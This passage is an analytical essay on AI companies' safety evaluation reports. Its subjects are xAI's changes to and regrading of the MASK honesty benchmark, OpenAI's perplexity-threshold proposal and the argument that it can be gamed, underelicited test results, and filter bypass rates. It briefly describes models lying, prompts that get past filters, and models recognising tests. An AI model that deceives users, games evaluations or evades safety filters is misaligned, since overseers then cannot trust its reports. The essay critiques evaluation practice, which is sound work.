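xAI's scores improved sharply from April 2026, but the company had also begun to change the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. It also lists 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI reported for that model the previous August. If xAI did not retest Grok 4 on the modified version, the two numbers are not comparable.

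xAI thought the improvement might come from Grok 4.20 following instructions better. The same ability had a cost. When testers changed the standing instructions to encourage misuse, Grok 4.20 co-operated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI reported this too, but someone who looked only at the honesty score would have missed it. The company gave no MASK score for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfere with theirs. Customers could therefore use a version that had no score to compare with the limit.

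According to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company tested the model with MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The change is reasonable in that an actor who plays a swindler is not lying to the audience, and a model that follows a script may not be either. But a model told to act as a press officer can mislead real readers with false press statements, even if it knows it is playing a role. Choosing which of these statements to count as lies is part of defining honesty.

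Regrading could greatly lower a model's dishonesty rate without any change in its behaviour. Suppose a model gives 600 false answers to 1,000 questions, and graders reclassify 200 of them as role-play. Its dishonesty rate falls from 60% to 40%, so it now passes a limit of 50%. xAI's published results don't show how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from regrading and how much from a more honest model. Scoring Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 on both versions would have shown this.

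xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* does compare two models on the same version. The dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% to 1.90%, or from about 7 lies per 1,000 questions to 19. Both rates are low, but this is at least a comparison that readers can interpret.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's SB 53, kept the MASK limit. The 2026 version, in force from 30 June, has no such limit and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the report on Grok 4.5, released about a week later, xAI called the MASK result a release indicator and not a pass/fail test.

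xAI probably did not drop the limit to get a failing model released, since its latest scores were far below 50%. An overall judgment could also be better than one crude number, especially if the number comes from a test with little bearing on the risk. But outsiders could spot the problem with Grok Code Fast 1 within days because xAI had committed itself to a figure. They have no similar way to show that the company made a bad overall judgment.

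Musk described Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK does not establish that claim, because the test compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. A model that believed a conspiracy theory could repeat it without being counted as dishonest.

### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on numerical limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

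Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model assigned the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Calculating it takes little compute and requires no human judges.

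This proposal uses a measure of capability to decide when a company must produce evidence of safety, which is more sensible than presenting capability as safety. The 2024 correlations offer it some support, because Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5% between computation and capability among models trained only to predict text. The amount of computation used in that training could therefore have served as a good guide to capability, at least while nobody had a reason to manipulate it.

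In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at finishing a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking. The model's perplexity would barely change, so the company would never have to show its safeguards.

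A company could also deliberately make its model worse at predicting the chosen text, or argue over which text to choose. These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but they do not rule out using it alongside tests of what finished models can do. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

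### Reports that do not support their conclusions

Even a sound test supports a safety claim only if the company explains how it got from the result to the claim. Critics said the evaluation reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 usually left out this explanation. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the company considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for high risk, but did not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

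The critics also thought that companies often got weaker performance from their models in tests than users would. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's results had not been good evidence of that. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker may be able to keep trying. A model that succeeds 15% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in eight independent tries about 73% of the time.

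Anthropic later conceded part of this when it revised its scaling policy, saying that its quick biology tests could not show whether the risk was high or low. xAI gave a similar explanation for Grok 4's results, writing that a high score on tests of dangerous knowledge shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". It relied on filters to block requests for such knowledge, which is a fair answer as long as the filters work. In tests of Grok 4.1, xAI's filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, but 20% when testers used prompts designed to get around it. The model itself might still have refused some of the requests the filter missed.

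Comparing a new model with its rivals can also excuse almost any result. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because its hacking score did not exceed those of the best existing models. If every company reasoned this way, models across the industry could keep getting better at hacking while each new one seemed to add no risk compared with its rivals.

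Honest mistakes can also make a model look safer than it is. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its test set, which it described as covering six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier evaluations had used only the English requests. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without. To its credit, xAI disclosed the error itself, but customers had been relying on the old figure for about three months.

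### What a useful report would contain

A score is much more informative if the company states its claim before running the test and says what result would prove it wrong. For example, a company that supplies a hospital chatbot might claim that relatives who try to get a patient's records will succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, and promise not to release the chatbot otherwise. The company should then report the result for every version that patients can use, along with the margin of error, the standing instructions given to the chatbot and the number of attempts allowed.

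Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. A company could also estimate how much of its model's safety improvement would be explained by greater capability. Suppose that among the supplier's earlier models, every 10-point rise in capability went with a 4-point rise in the safety score. If the new model is 20 points more capable, its safety score should rise by about 8 without any special effort. A rise of 9 would be weak evidence that new safety work had helped, while a rise of 15 would be much stronger evidence. This comparison would make the supplier's opening claim of a 15-point gain much easier to judge, though it would not prove what caused the gain.

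A supplier that changes a test should score the old and new models on both versions. On honesty tests, it should give separate figures for lies, evasions and honest answers. It should also disclose how many candidate models it tested before choosing one.

Outside testers should run part of the evaluation on questions the supplier has never seen. xAI reported testing Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 on 1,000 MASK questions, the same number as in the benchmark's public set, which excludes 500 held-back questions.

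The supplier can then compare the test results with what happens in real use. If the chatbot revealed records in 0.5% of trials but does so in 4% of real attempts at the hospital, the trials were too easy or the model recognised them as tests. Publishing both figures would embarrass the supplier, but the next hospital could use them to judge how much to trust the test.
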